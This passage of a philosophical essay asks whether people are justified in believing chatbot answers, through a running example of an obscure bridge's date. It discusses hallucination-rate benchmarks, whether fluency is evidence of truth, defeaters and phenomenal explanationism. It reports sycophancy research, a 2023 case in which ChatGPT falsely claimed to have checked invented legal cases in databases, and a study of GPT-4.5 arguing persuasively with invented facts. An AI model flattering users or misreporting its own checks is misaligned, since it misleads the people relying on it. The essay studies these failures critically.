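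For a reliabilist, it would then not matter that the chatbot has no reasons of its own for saying 1931, as long as it reliably passes on what the county's records show. Hila is stricter, holding that people may accept a great deal from reliable sources but have a duty to keep evaluating them. Hila also concedes that models sometimes invent answers, which limits their reliability, and that a model trained on bad information will reproduce it.

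"Transmission" also doesn't cover everything models do. A model that gives a typical year for a bridge it has no record of is not passing on anyone's finding about that bridge. The AI systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 weren't passing on findings either, since nobody had established those results before. Untransmitted outputs include both guesses and theorems, so we can't tell how often models are right just from where they get their information.

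### What a hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis measures factual recall with a benchmark, or standard test, called AA-Omniscience. Its questions come from business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and a model may decline to answer. When the company launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 questions, a tenth of the total. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures for each model:

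- **Accuracy** is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly.
- **The hallucination rate** starts from the questions that it does *not* answer correctly, and is the percentage of these on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.
- **The net score** is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.

Hallucination rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

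GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 per cent leaves out every question that the model got right, so it is not the share of its answers that are false. The two figures can be far apart. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the October leaderboard, answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22 per cent wrongly. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got 680 right and 220 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 100. Its hallucination rate is therefore 220 out of 320, or 69 per cent, while the share of its definite answers that are false is 220 out of 900, or 24 per cent.

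In general, if a model answers a proportion *a* of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, the share of its definite answers that are right is

a / (a + h × (1 − a)).

The leaderboard gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which together determine its accuracy. If it gets *r* per cent right and *w* per cent wrong, then r − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − r), so *r* is about 59 and *w* about 5. The same calculation works for Claude Opus 5.5, which has a net score of 48.

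| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Partial answer or none | 10 | 17 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 50% | 11% |
| Definite answers that are right | 76% | 79% | 93% |

A user who follows the default rule and can't spot mistakes should care most about the bottom row. She would learn more truths from Claude Fable 5.1 than from Gemini 4 Carbon, but she would pick up more than four times as many falsehoods. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If it gets 65 per cent of the questions right, then with its hallucination rate of 59 per cent it gets about 21 per cent wrong, and about 76 per cent of its definite answers are right.

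Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate partly because it so often declines to answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. If it reached that maximum, it got about 2 per cent wrong, and 96 per cent of its definite answers were right.

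Comparing hallucination rates alone can make the less reliable of two models look better. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 6 of the other 10 wrong and declines to answer the rest, a hallucination rate of 60 per cent. Another answers only 30 correctly, gets 7 of the other 70 wrong and declines the rest, a rate of 10 per cent. The first model's definite answers are right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the second.

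Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess when a model does not know the answer. That is a fair summary, but the test can't distinguish a guess from a false date the model has stored, and it counts a lucky guess as correct.

### How the questions change the figures

AA-Omniscience is deliberately difficult. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the models, and most scores fell although no model had got worse. So 76 per cent is a poor estimate of how often Claude Fable 5.1 answers everyday questions correctly.

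The figure also depends on whether a model has to be right on a single try or every time. Suppose the developer asks his model 100 easy questions, each in three different wordings. It gets 90 right in all three wordings and the other 10 right in only two. On a single try it is right about 97 per cent of the time, but it is right every time on only 90 per cent of the questions.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The single-try figure applies to a user who asks once and believes the reply. The stricter figure matters more to a developer whose customers will ask the same thing in many different ways. Some tests report the stricter figure, including Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), in which models interpreted scientific images in 161 tasks. Each task was run three times, and the leading model got all three runs right on 103 tasks, or 64 per cent.

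The criterion for success can also be stricter than a count of true sentences. In the company's version of a test by the legal AI firm Harvey, models complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A document that contains a material fabrication receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is part of what Humphreys wanted, since no number of correct statements can make up for one serious error in the same document.

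Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score the model reached at any effort setting. A customer who uses a lower setting is using a different process and may get worse answers. Artificial Analysis advises people to choose a model based on how they will use it rather than on its overall performance, because models that do well in one field may do less well in another.

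The figures also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in the first round of AA-Omniscience in 2025, only four of 40 models got more answers right than wrong, and the best had a net score of 13. Within a year the best score was 54, on a version that was harder for most models. Some of the progress came from fewer wrong guesses, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives as one reason for that model's improvement.

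### One answer to one question

Suppose the bridge user finds out that her chatbot runs on Gemini 4 Carbon, and that about 93 per cent of the model's definite answers on AA-Omniscience are right. If she knew nothing that set her question apart from those in the test, she could reasonably be about 93 per cent confident in the answer 1931. But she knows that the bridge is obscure, and models may do worse on obscure subjects. Perhaps the chatbot also searched the web, which may have helped.

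An average can hide a large difference of this kind. Suppose a chatbot is right 98 per cent of the time on familiar topics and 67 per cent of the time on obscure ones. If 84 of every 100 questions are about familiar topics and the other 16 are about obscure ones, its average is still 93 per cent. For the bridge, 67 per cent is the better estimate of the chatbot's reliability.

This suggests using the figure for the narrowest group of questions that resembles one's own. But narrower groups contain fewer cases, so the model's true rate on them is less certain. If the developer's model is right about 134 of his 200 bridges, its share is 67 per cent, and if these bridges are a fair sample, its true rate on such bridges is probably between about 60 and 73 per cent. The six stone footbridges in the user's county are more like the user's bridge. If the model is right about four of them, the share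 is again 67 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent.

The generality problem is less troublesome here than in Goldman's theory. A reliabilist needs to know which process determines whether the user's belief is justified, but the user only needs the most informative reliability figure she can get, and she can change it when she learns more. If she has only the developer's figure of 67 per cent, she should think 1931 more likely than any other year, but she would do well to put a question mark after it in her photo caption.

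## Whether fluency is a sign of truth

The chatbot gave the date of the bridge as 1931 in a clear, assured sentence that a local historian might have written. Magnus argues that the quality of the sentence should not make the user more confident in that date than the accuracy figures alone would, although the same sentence from a person might be some evidence that she knew the subject.

### Writing like an expert

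People often judge an unfamiliar writer by style. Someone who writes about particle physics the way physicists do probably knows some physics. Magnus uses Harry Collins and Robert Evans's term for proficiency in the language of a subject, "interactional expertise". A few people learn to talk like physicists without understanding physics, but most learn some physics in the process, so style is a fair sign of knowledge.

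Fluency is not a reliable sign of truth in a language model's answers, because training on existing text teaches a model to write like an expert on almost any subject, including subjects on which it is often wrong. For example, a model can name every part of a bridge correctly and still get the bridge's date wrong.

Magnus finds that other familiar ways of judging a source also work badly. A reader can reject an answer because its content is implausible. ChatGPT once told him that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing what the thesis says. But he thinks plausibility is little reason to trust an answer, because a chatbot does not distinguish guesses from assertions. He also doubts that consulting several chatbots is much better than consulting one, and asks why someone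 who also consults traditional sources would need the chatbot. One answer is that she can use it to find out what to look up.

His doubts about calibration, or testing a source on what one already knows, matter more because people seem to generalise in this way without deciding to. We expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that people generalise about language models in a similar way, although a model's strengths may not go together as a person's do.

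Finally, a reader may believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it models only what people say and has no concern for whether any of it is true.

### What has changed since Magnus wrote

Magnus published his paper in January 2025 and took his examples from earlier chatbots, so some of the limits he describes are out of date. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. Chatbots that search the web can now look up a source and quote it.

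Magnus also says that a chatbot gives no warning when it is speculating. Some current models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, often decline to guess, though other leading models guess much more readily.

His claim that a chatbot models only discourse is harder to assess. He argues that a model trained on everything people write about chess would sometimes make illegal moves, or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. He grants that researchers found a representation of the board inside a model trained only on Othello games, but he expects a general chatbot to be less dependable because so much other text influences its replies. The AI proofs of open conjectures in 2026 count against any such general limit, since a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. Evidently these systems can be right even if they have no concern for truth.

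None of this makes fluency a sign of truth again. A chatbot with web search can summarise a page about the wrong bridge as fluently as a page about the right one.

### What fluency adds to the accuracy rate

Bayes' theorem shows how much the wording of an answer is worth as evidence. Let T be the hypothesis that the answer is true and F the fact that its wording is fluent. The theorem implies that

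P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the answer is true before anyone considers its wording. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how often true answers are fluent with how often false answers are.

Suppose 90 per cent of a source's answers are true, so the odds that a given answer is true are 9 to 1. If true answers are three times as likely as false ones to be fluent, the odds for a fluent answer rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.964. This could be the case with a human writer. If true and false answers are equally likely to be fluent, the probability stays at 0.9.

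A reader also learns little from an answer's fluency if nearly every answer is fluent. Whatever the likelihood ratio, P(true | fluent) cannot exceed P(true) / P(fluent). If 99 per cent of a chatbot's answers are fluent and 90 per cent are true, a fluent answer has at most a 90.9 per cent chance of being true (0.9 / 0.99), even if every answer that isn't fluent is false.

The developer can measure the ratio on his 200 bridges. Suppose an editor who does not know the dates marks 120 of the 134 correct answers as well written, and 59 of the 66 wrong ones. Of the 179 well-written answers, 67 per cent are correct, the same share as in the whole sample, so how well an answer reads does not help the developer judge whether it is correct.

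Magnus's argument therefore removes one reason to believe an answer but gives no reason to disbelieve it. A user who knows that her chatbot is right nine times in ten on questions like hers can still be 90 per cent confident in its answer, but her confidence has to rest on that rate. If she ignores the rate and believes the answer because it sounds expert, she is like the person who believes in evolution because of a tarot reader. If she does not know the rate, she cannot work it out from how well the answer is written.

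### What readers do

Experiments suggest that readers treat wording as evidence and are poor at telling true answers from false ones by reading them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

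If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, a reader who cannot tell them apart will be more confident in the correct one half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct answer about 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' accuracy that their explanations did not convey.

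In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising correct answers. People also trusted answers less when the explanation began "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability for its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can therefore make wording informative again by getting their models to hedge more often when they are wrong.

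Hedges that don't match an answer's accuracy can mislead just as easily. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Half of the versions were wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration instead of dividing. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63, a difference of 0.15. Among those who saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, high confidence raised the average rating by the same amount, from 3.62 to 3.77, whether or not the answer was right.

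In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people use the same source repeatedly. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

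| Students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant). Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Only 17 per cent of the confident students adopted an answer that the model displayed without arguing for it, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation.

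The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to be persuasive and allowed it to invent facts, so these figures do not show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. They do show that a model's record, good or bad, matters little to readers who never learn the right answers. Knowing something about the subject helped students judge what the model told them. In first conversations, about questions the students felt sure of, the model persuaded 84 per cent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. The bridge user has no such knowledge, and nobody will tell her the right date afterwards.

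Many people come close to accepting AI answers by default. Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American AI users whether they assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise, and the average reply was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time. Those who could consult an AI declined much less often, even though all its answers were wrong.

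In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real conversations, including about 369,000 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable answer. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges, though some of the other users may have checked elsewhere. A word search found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of the chatbots' answers, but a small manual check suggests that about a third of these matches were mistaken. Only 1.33 per cent of the answers contained a web address. A chatbot can easily write "according to county records", but without the record, the phrase is only a feature of style, like fluency.

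### Answers that please

Training can also affect the content of answers, by favouring those that people like. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

The usual explanation starts with the stage of training in which people compare replies. Suppose a user writes that a bridge opened in 1931. One reply agrees, and another politely corrects the date to 1934. A rater who does not know the date can judge only how the replies read, and may prefer the one that agrees. If raters choose it 60% of the time across many such pairs, training makes the model more likely to agree with users' mistakes, even though nobody intended this.

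Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people can rate a more accurate model lower than a less accurate one. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On factual questions where a user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 59.6 per cent. But people who discussed policy or their own writing with the objective version found it less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. A developer who relied on such ratings might reject the more accurate model.

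However, preference training may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example replies, their scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Larger commercial models may differ, but for these three the choice of example replies probably mattered more than the raters did.

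Sycophancy varies widely with the model and the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that models could answer correctly even when the researchers swapped the options. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the small model Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to 32.8 per cent of these questions. When the user pushed back without giving a reason, Llama changed 38.6 per cent of its answers, but Gemma-2-9B changed only 0.8 per cent. These are older models, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave people more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

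### An opinion that comes back

A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is weak evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bridge opened in 1931 and asks, "It opened in 1931, didn't it?" If the chatbot says yes to 95 per cent of such suggestions when they are right and 60 per cent when they are wrong, its yes should raise her estimate only to 61 per cent.

She would learn more by asking "When did it open?" in a new conversation. Suppose the chatbot gives the right year 67 per cent of the time, and would give 1931 by mistake only 3 per cent of the time, because its wrong answers are spread over many years. If it answers 1931, her probability rises to about 96 per cent. Both replies might read "It opened in 1931", but the second is much better evidence because she did not supply the date.

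Jill's belief that Jack was angry made his face look angry to her. She could not easily get a second view, because she would have had to look at him without her belief affecting what she saw. A user's opinion influences the chatbot through a question that is still on her screen. The user can reread it, notice that she suggested the date, and ask again without it, so she has less excuse than Jill for mistaking agreement for confirmation.

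If a guidebook gave her good reason to believe 1931 and the chatbot merely agrees with her, she should not count the guidebook's evidence twice, just as Jill should not count Jack's email twice.

### Whether models are bullshitters

Magnus thinks everything a chatbot produces is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

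In *Output first*, Wyatt traces much of the current debate to *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is not. They hold that language models produce at least the soft kind.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that calling every output bullshit treats a model as a careless person, although it may be incapable of either care or carelessness. They add that some models have been trained for correctness, and that the label puts an invented list of articles in the same class as a useful criticism of an essay. The objection seems right. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because the temperature determines them. Someone deciding whether to believe the dates a chatbot gives for bridges needs to know how much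 the facts about those bridges affect its answers.

Wyatt proposes judging the output alone. He counts an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles are then bullshit and the useful criticism is not. But this account seems too harsh on honest mistakes. If a careful historian misreads a faded ledger and gives the user the wrong year, her answer may not further the user's inquiry at all, but it is hardly bullshit. A lucky guess, however, would not count as bullshit. The user also cannot tell whether the answer 1931 is bullshit in this sense without knowing whether it helps, which largely depends on whether it is true.

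Wyatt's account of bullshitting is more useful to her. He says something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles and made to answer every question. It would be bullshitting if asked when Sally Hemings was born, whereas a model trained on plenty of material about early American history would not. This is close to a reliabilist's question about which process produced the answer, and it means the same chatbot can bullshit about footbridges but not about capital cities.

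Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that language models are bullshitters but argues that people can still learn from them. He imagines a bored gallery visitor who tries to sound clever by saying that the village in Monet's *Haystacks* shows both stasis and change. The visitor's companion studies the paintings and sees that this is true. When he admits he was bullshitting, she keeps what she learned, because she no longer relies on his word.

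Landes concludes that we can learn from a chatbot about anything within our "epistemic reach", meaning whatever we could find out for ourselves with enough effort. For example, a programmer can run the code a model wrote, and a reader can think through a model's argument against eating meat. Phenomenal conservatism also supports the default rule best where readers can see for themselves that an answer is right.

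A user cannot check when an old bridge opened by watching it open. Landes compares such facts to how long a friend slept last night. If the friend always understates his sleep and says he slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. Landes thinks we could infer nothing if he were bullshitting, since his answer would have no connection with how long he slept. But a chatbot's dates can be connected with the true dates whether or not the chatbot cares about truth, and the developer can measure how strong the connection is. If the chatbot is right about 67 per cent of little-known bridges, someone who knows this can learn something from the answer "1931" without seeing any record of the opening.

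## Whether knowing that models err is already a defeater

Most users don't know how often chatbots are right about little-known bridges. They have only heard that chatbots make things up, or seen a notice on the chat page that answers may contain mistakes. The default rule lets the bridge user accept the answer 1931 unless she knows of a reason not to. If the notice is such a reason, anyone who has read it can accept almost no answers under the rule. Otherwise, a defender of the rule has to explain why people may go on accepting answers from a source they know is sometimes wrong.

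### What a general warning takes away

Suppose the user has read the notice and knows nothing else about the chatbot's mistakes. What she has read might remove all her justification for believing the answer, 1931, lower it to match the chatbot's accuracy rate, or make no difference until something connects the chatbot's errors with her question.

Knowing that a source makes mistakes seems unlikely to remove all justification for believing it, because people know this about every source they use. Someone who once found a misprint in a railway timetable can still use it to catch a train. Nothing in the wording marks a chatbot's false answers, but this is also true of misprints in a timetable. A source that is right 99 times in 100 is excellent even if its one mistake looks just like its correct answers.

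Graham and Lyons explain in *The Structure of Defeat* that, on Pollock's early definition of a defeater, a person who has a reason for a belief and a defeater for that reason no longer has any reason for the belief. Pollock later allowed for partial defeat, and Graham and Lyons also offer definitions on which defeat comes in degrees.

An example from Huemer's *No Need for Explanation* supports the view that justification should match the known rate. A blindfolded woman enters a room, knowing that one wall is green and another is white but lit to look exactly like the green one. She takes off the blindfold and sees a wall that looks green. Huemer thinks she should be 50 per cent confident that it is green. A user who knows how often her chatbot is right about little-known bridges can set her confidence in its answer of 1931 the same way. Learning the rate can also raise her confidence if she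 had supposed that chatbots only guess.

However, the notice doesn't include an error rate. It is true whether a chatbot gets one answer in a thousand wrong or one in two. Users who thought that chatbots never err can learn from it that they do, but other users learn little about how much to doubt a chatbot's answers.

The possibility of error can be a reason for doubt even when nothing connects it with the question at hand. With a chatbot, such a connection could be that the bridge is obscure, or that the user suggested the date herself. The woman in the room has nothing to suggest that she is facing the white wall rather than the green one, but she should still doubt what she sees. The view that a connection is required does fit much of everyday life. If a colleague mentions that he had soup for lunch, nobody doubts him on the ground that people sometimes misremember, though they might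 if he were describing a lunch ten years ago. We can ignore the general possibility of error when he describes today's lunch because people so rarely misremember something that recent.

So the most plausible view is that justification should match the known error rate. This view also explains why a reason for doubt should be connected with the question, since knowing that the bridge is obscure changes which rate applies. It implies that knowing only that models sometimes err is a weak defeater. The default rule should therefore let a reason for doubt prevent acceptance only if it leaves too little justification for belief. Otherwise even an error rate of one in a million would prevent a user from accepting any answer.

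### Thinking about why something seems true

A person may be able to lose justification without learning anything about error rates. Moretti, in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, argues that this can happen when she merely thinks about how things seem to her:

1. It clearly seems to someone that there is a cat on the mat, and she has no defeaters. If phenomenal conservatism is true, this seeming alone justifies her in believing that there is a cat.
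2. She then notices the experience and forms the belief that it seems to her that there is a cat.
3. She wonders what caused the experience. Perhaps there is a cat, or perhaps she is hallucinating because of a drug she took by accident.
4. If she has no independent justification for ruling out the explanations on which there is no cat, she is no longer justified in believing that there is one.
5. If she does have it, perhaps because she knows that such hallucinations are rare, she can still be justified. But she now has to infer that there is a cat from her belief about the experience and her reasons for preferring one explanation of it.
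6. Either way, the seeming no longer justifies her belief by itself.

Suppose a retired bridge inspector reads a chatbot's reply that gives 1931 as a bridge's date, and the date immediately seems right to him. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes could then lead him to wonder where that impression came from. It may come from his years of looking at bridges, or just from having read the date in a confident sentence. If he has no reason to prefer the first explanation, Moretti's argument implies that he is no longer justified in believing the date. If he remembers that his impressions of bridges have usually been right, he may still be justified, but partly because of that record. The bridge user has less justification to lose in this way, because the date never seemed true to her on its own and she needed an inference from the start.

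Moretti does not think people have a general duty to reflect in this way, because they have so many seemings at once that examining each would paralyse them. This is a good reason not to require reflection for eyesight, but a weaker one for chatbots, since a user may read only ten answers in an evening, with a notice about mistakes in front of her the whole time.

A reviewer of Moretti's paper questioned step 4. The reviewer argued that because it does not seem to the woman that she has taken a drug, she has no new evidence against her belief about the cat, so her original justification should stand. Moretti answers that once she realises the experience could have other causes, the fact that it feels true is intuitively no longer enough to justify her belief. This answer does little more than repeat step 4, so it will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition.

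Moretti and the philosopher Kevin McCain later argued for it in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, using the example of a walker who seems to see a dog on the trail. When she reflects that she has only a mental representation of a dog, and that representations can be wrong, the visual image stays the same. But McCain and Moretti think it loses its feel of truth, because she now experiences the dog as something that may or may not be there. Phenomenal conservatives hold that this feel is what justifies belief, so on their view the experience no longer justifies her belief that a dog is there.

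This argument is hard to reconcile with familiar illusions, such as the stick that looks bent in water. If thinking about an experience were enough to stop it from feeling true, the illusion would have stopped feeling true long ago and would no longer be a seeming.

### Serious possibilities of error

McAllister has a different reply, which McCain and Moretti discuss in *Defending Phenomenal Explanationism*. McAllister thinks Moretti's problem depends on a principle he calls Fragility, according to which someone who becomes aware that a seeming could be mistaken loses the justification it gave her until she independently verifies that it is reliable. He thinks this is true only of serious possibilities of error. A woman who seems to see a dog outside can ignore the possibility that she is in a computer simulation. But if she did not get a good look and knows there are coyotes around, she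 should take seriously the possibility that the animal is a coyote.

By this standard, phenomenal conservatives can defend trust in eyesight without defending trust in everything a chatbot writes. Users have no reason to think they live in a simulation, but models do give false dates for obscure bridges. How serious the possibility of error is depends on the question. The possibility that a current chatbot is wrong about the capital of France is more like the simulation, while the possibility that it is wrong about a Welsh footbridge is more like the coyote.

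McCain and Moretti accept the distinction but think it favours their own theory. Whether a possibility is serious depends on the person's background evidence, and they think phenomenal conservatives have not explained how. Huemer does explain defeat in general. On his account, people want to believe what is true and avoid what is false, so it no longer makes sense to trust an appearance once they have evidence that it is a poor guide. This explains why background evidence matters, but not how much is needed to make a possibility serious.

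### What best explains the answer

McCain and Moretti call their theory phenomenal explanationism. It keeps the idea that justification ultimately rests on how things appear, but denies that an appearance justifies belief through its feel alone. An appearance that p justifies believing p only if the truth of p belongs to the best explanation of why the person has that appearance. McCain and Moretti, in *Explaining Phenomenal Explanationism*, give the full theory. A person is justified in believing p if and only if:

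1. She has evidence, which consists of appearances and of beliefs that appearances justify.
2. Either p is the best explanation of some of this evidence, and a sufficiently good one, or such an explanation would explain p's being true significantly better than p's being false.
3. Nothing else in her evidence prevents p from meeting the second condition.

She does not have to work out the explanation herself, and it can be false. The best explanation is the one that would help most in understanding the evidence if it were true.

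For example, someone seems to hear a dog barking next door. Normally, the best explanation is that there is a dog. If she knows she has taken a medicine that makes people hallucinate barking, another explanation is about as good, so she has much less justification for believing there is a dog. On this theory, an undercutting defeater works by supplying a rival explanation. Merely noticing that she seems to hear a dog does not supply one, so McCain and Moretti think their theory avoids the problem of reflective awareness.

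The theory also covers testimony. On this view, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker tells her if and only if its truth best explains why the speaker said it. The chatbot may have given the bridge user 1931 because it drew on a record of the true date, but it may also have produced a typical year or used a record of another bridge with the same name.

Models learn from human testimony, but Reynolds argues that this supports their answers only if the corrections people make to fit the facts survive selection and training. Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of human writing more consistently than exact wording, the source of a claim or people's reasons for doubting it. For example, a model may well have lost the date of one bridge in one county record, even if it has kept the general pattern of when builders favoured that kind of bridge. The true date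 therefore explains a model's answer about the Golden Gate Bridge, which thousands of texts mention, much better than it explains an answer about a bridge that hardly anyone has written about.

Hila lists several causes of invented answers, including the training data, the training process and the way a model selects its words. Some of the researchers Hila cites think that developers can never eliminate such answers entirely. That gives the user a possible rival explanation for any answer, though not necessarily a good one. Likewise, the medicine would hardly matter if it caused hallucinations in one patient in a million.

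Since fluency is no guide, she cannot tell which explanation is right by reading the reply. Seeing the model's reasoning doesn't help much either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that reasoning models' answers are often more orderly and persuasive, which can make false ones harder to spot. The reasoning can also contain made-up claims.

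Phenomenal explanationism can set a stricter standard than accuracy. Suppose the developer's model is right about 134 of his 200 bridges, but 14 of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The true date then explains only 120 of the 200 answers, or 60 per cent, although 67 per cent are correct. McCain and Moretti give no figure for how good an explanation must be, so it is unclear whether someone who knew these numbers would be justified in believing the next answer.

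Huemer objects that the theory is too flexible. He thinks people's opinions about which explanations are good depend on which beliefs they already consider justified, so nobody can use those beliefs to test the theory. McCain and Moretti reply that Huemer must be able to test it, since he claims to have found cases their theory gets wrong. For chatbots, the developer's count also helps, because it is evidence of how often the true date explains an answer, whatever anyone thinks about justification.

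In one of Huemer's cases, a hundred expert logicians credibly tell someone that a certain logical truth has been refuted. Every explanation of her evidence entails that truth, so on this theory the experts cannot defeat her justification for it. McCain and Moretti accept this but say that she could no longer hold the belief on a good basis. Likewise, if a chatbot stated a theorem correctly, everyone would already have justification for the theorem, however many mistakes the chatbot was known to make. But a user who simply took its word might still believe the theorem on a bad basis.

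On this theory, the inspector's impression that 1931 is right would do little to justify believing it. McCain and Moretti think an appearance can justify belief by itself only if it seems to present what makes the belief true, as when someone sees a cat's tail beside a pole. Hearing a dog in another room gives less justification, and an impression with no accompanying sensation gives hardly any. Such an impression makes believing something more reasonable than disbelieving it, but not more reasonable than suspending judgement. *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism* (2026) objects that their account of the cat's tail over-intellectualises ordinary perception.

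McAllister also doubts that people hold their beliefs *because* of what explains their evidence. If they do not, this theory implies that most of their beliefs are unjustified as they hold them, even if good justification is available to them. He returned to the issue in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification* (2026). McCain and Moretti answer that an unreflective person need only be disposed to have it appear to her that her evidence supports the belief. A user who accepts answers out of habit may have that disposition, but not if she would have no idea why the reply supports 1931.

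The bridge user knows that models invent answers and that the bridge is obscure. Given this, the hypothesis that the chatbot made up a typical year may explain its reply about as well as the hypothesis that the year is correct. If so, phenomenal explanationism does not justify her in believing the reply. She would have a better case if the chatbot had quoted a page from the county archive.

### Evidence a person should have had

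Suppose instead that she has never read the notice or looked into how often chatbots are wrong. Can she be justified just because she knows so little?

Some philosophers think that a person's justification can depend on what she ought to believe. Jennifer Lackey calls a claim a "normative defeater" if a person's evidence justifies believing it, she ought to believe it, and believing it would give her a reason for doubt. In her example, an otherwise reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice rejects this for no good reason, then sees a car accident and believes what she sees. Lackey thinks Alice's belief about the accident is unjustified because she ought to believe that her eyesight is unreliable.

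Graham and Lyons agree that Alice is unjustified, but think the optometrist's word is enough to explain why. People who lose justification often have no duty to believe anything new. In Pollock's example, someone who hears conflicting reports about rain has no duty to believe that it is dry. On either explanation, a user who reads good evidence that her chatbot is unreliable cannot keep her justification by refusing to believe that evidence.

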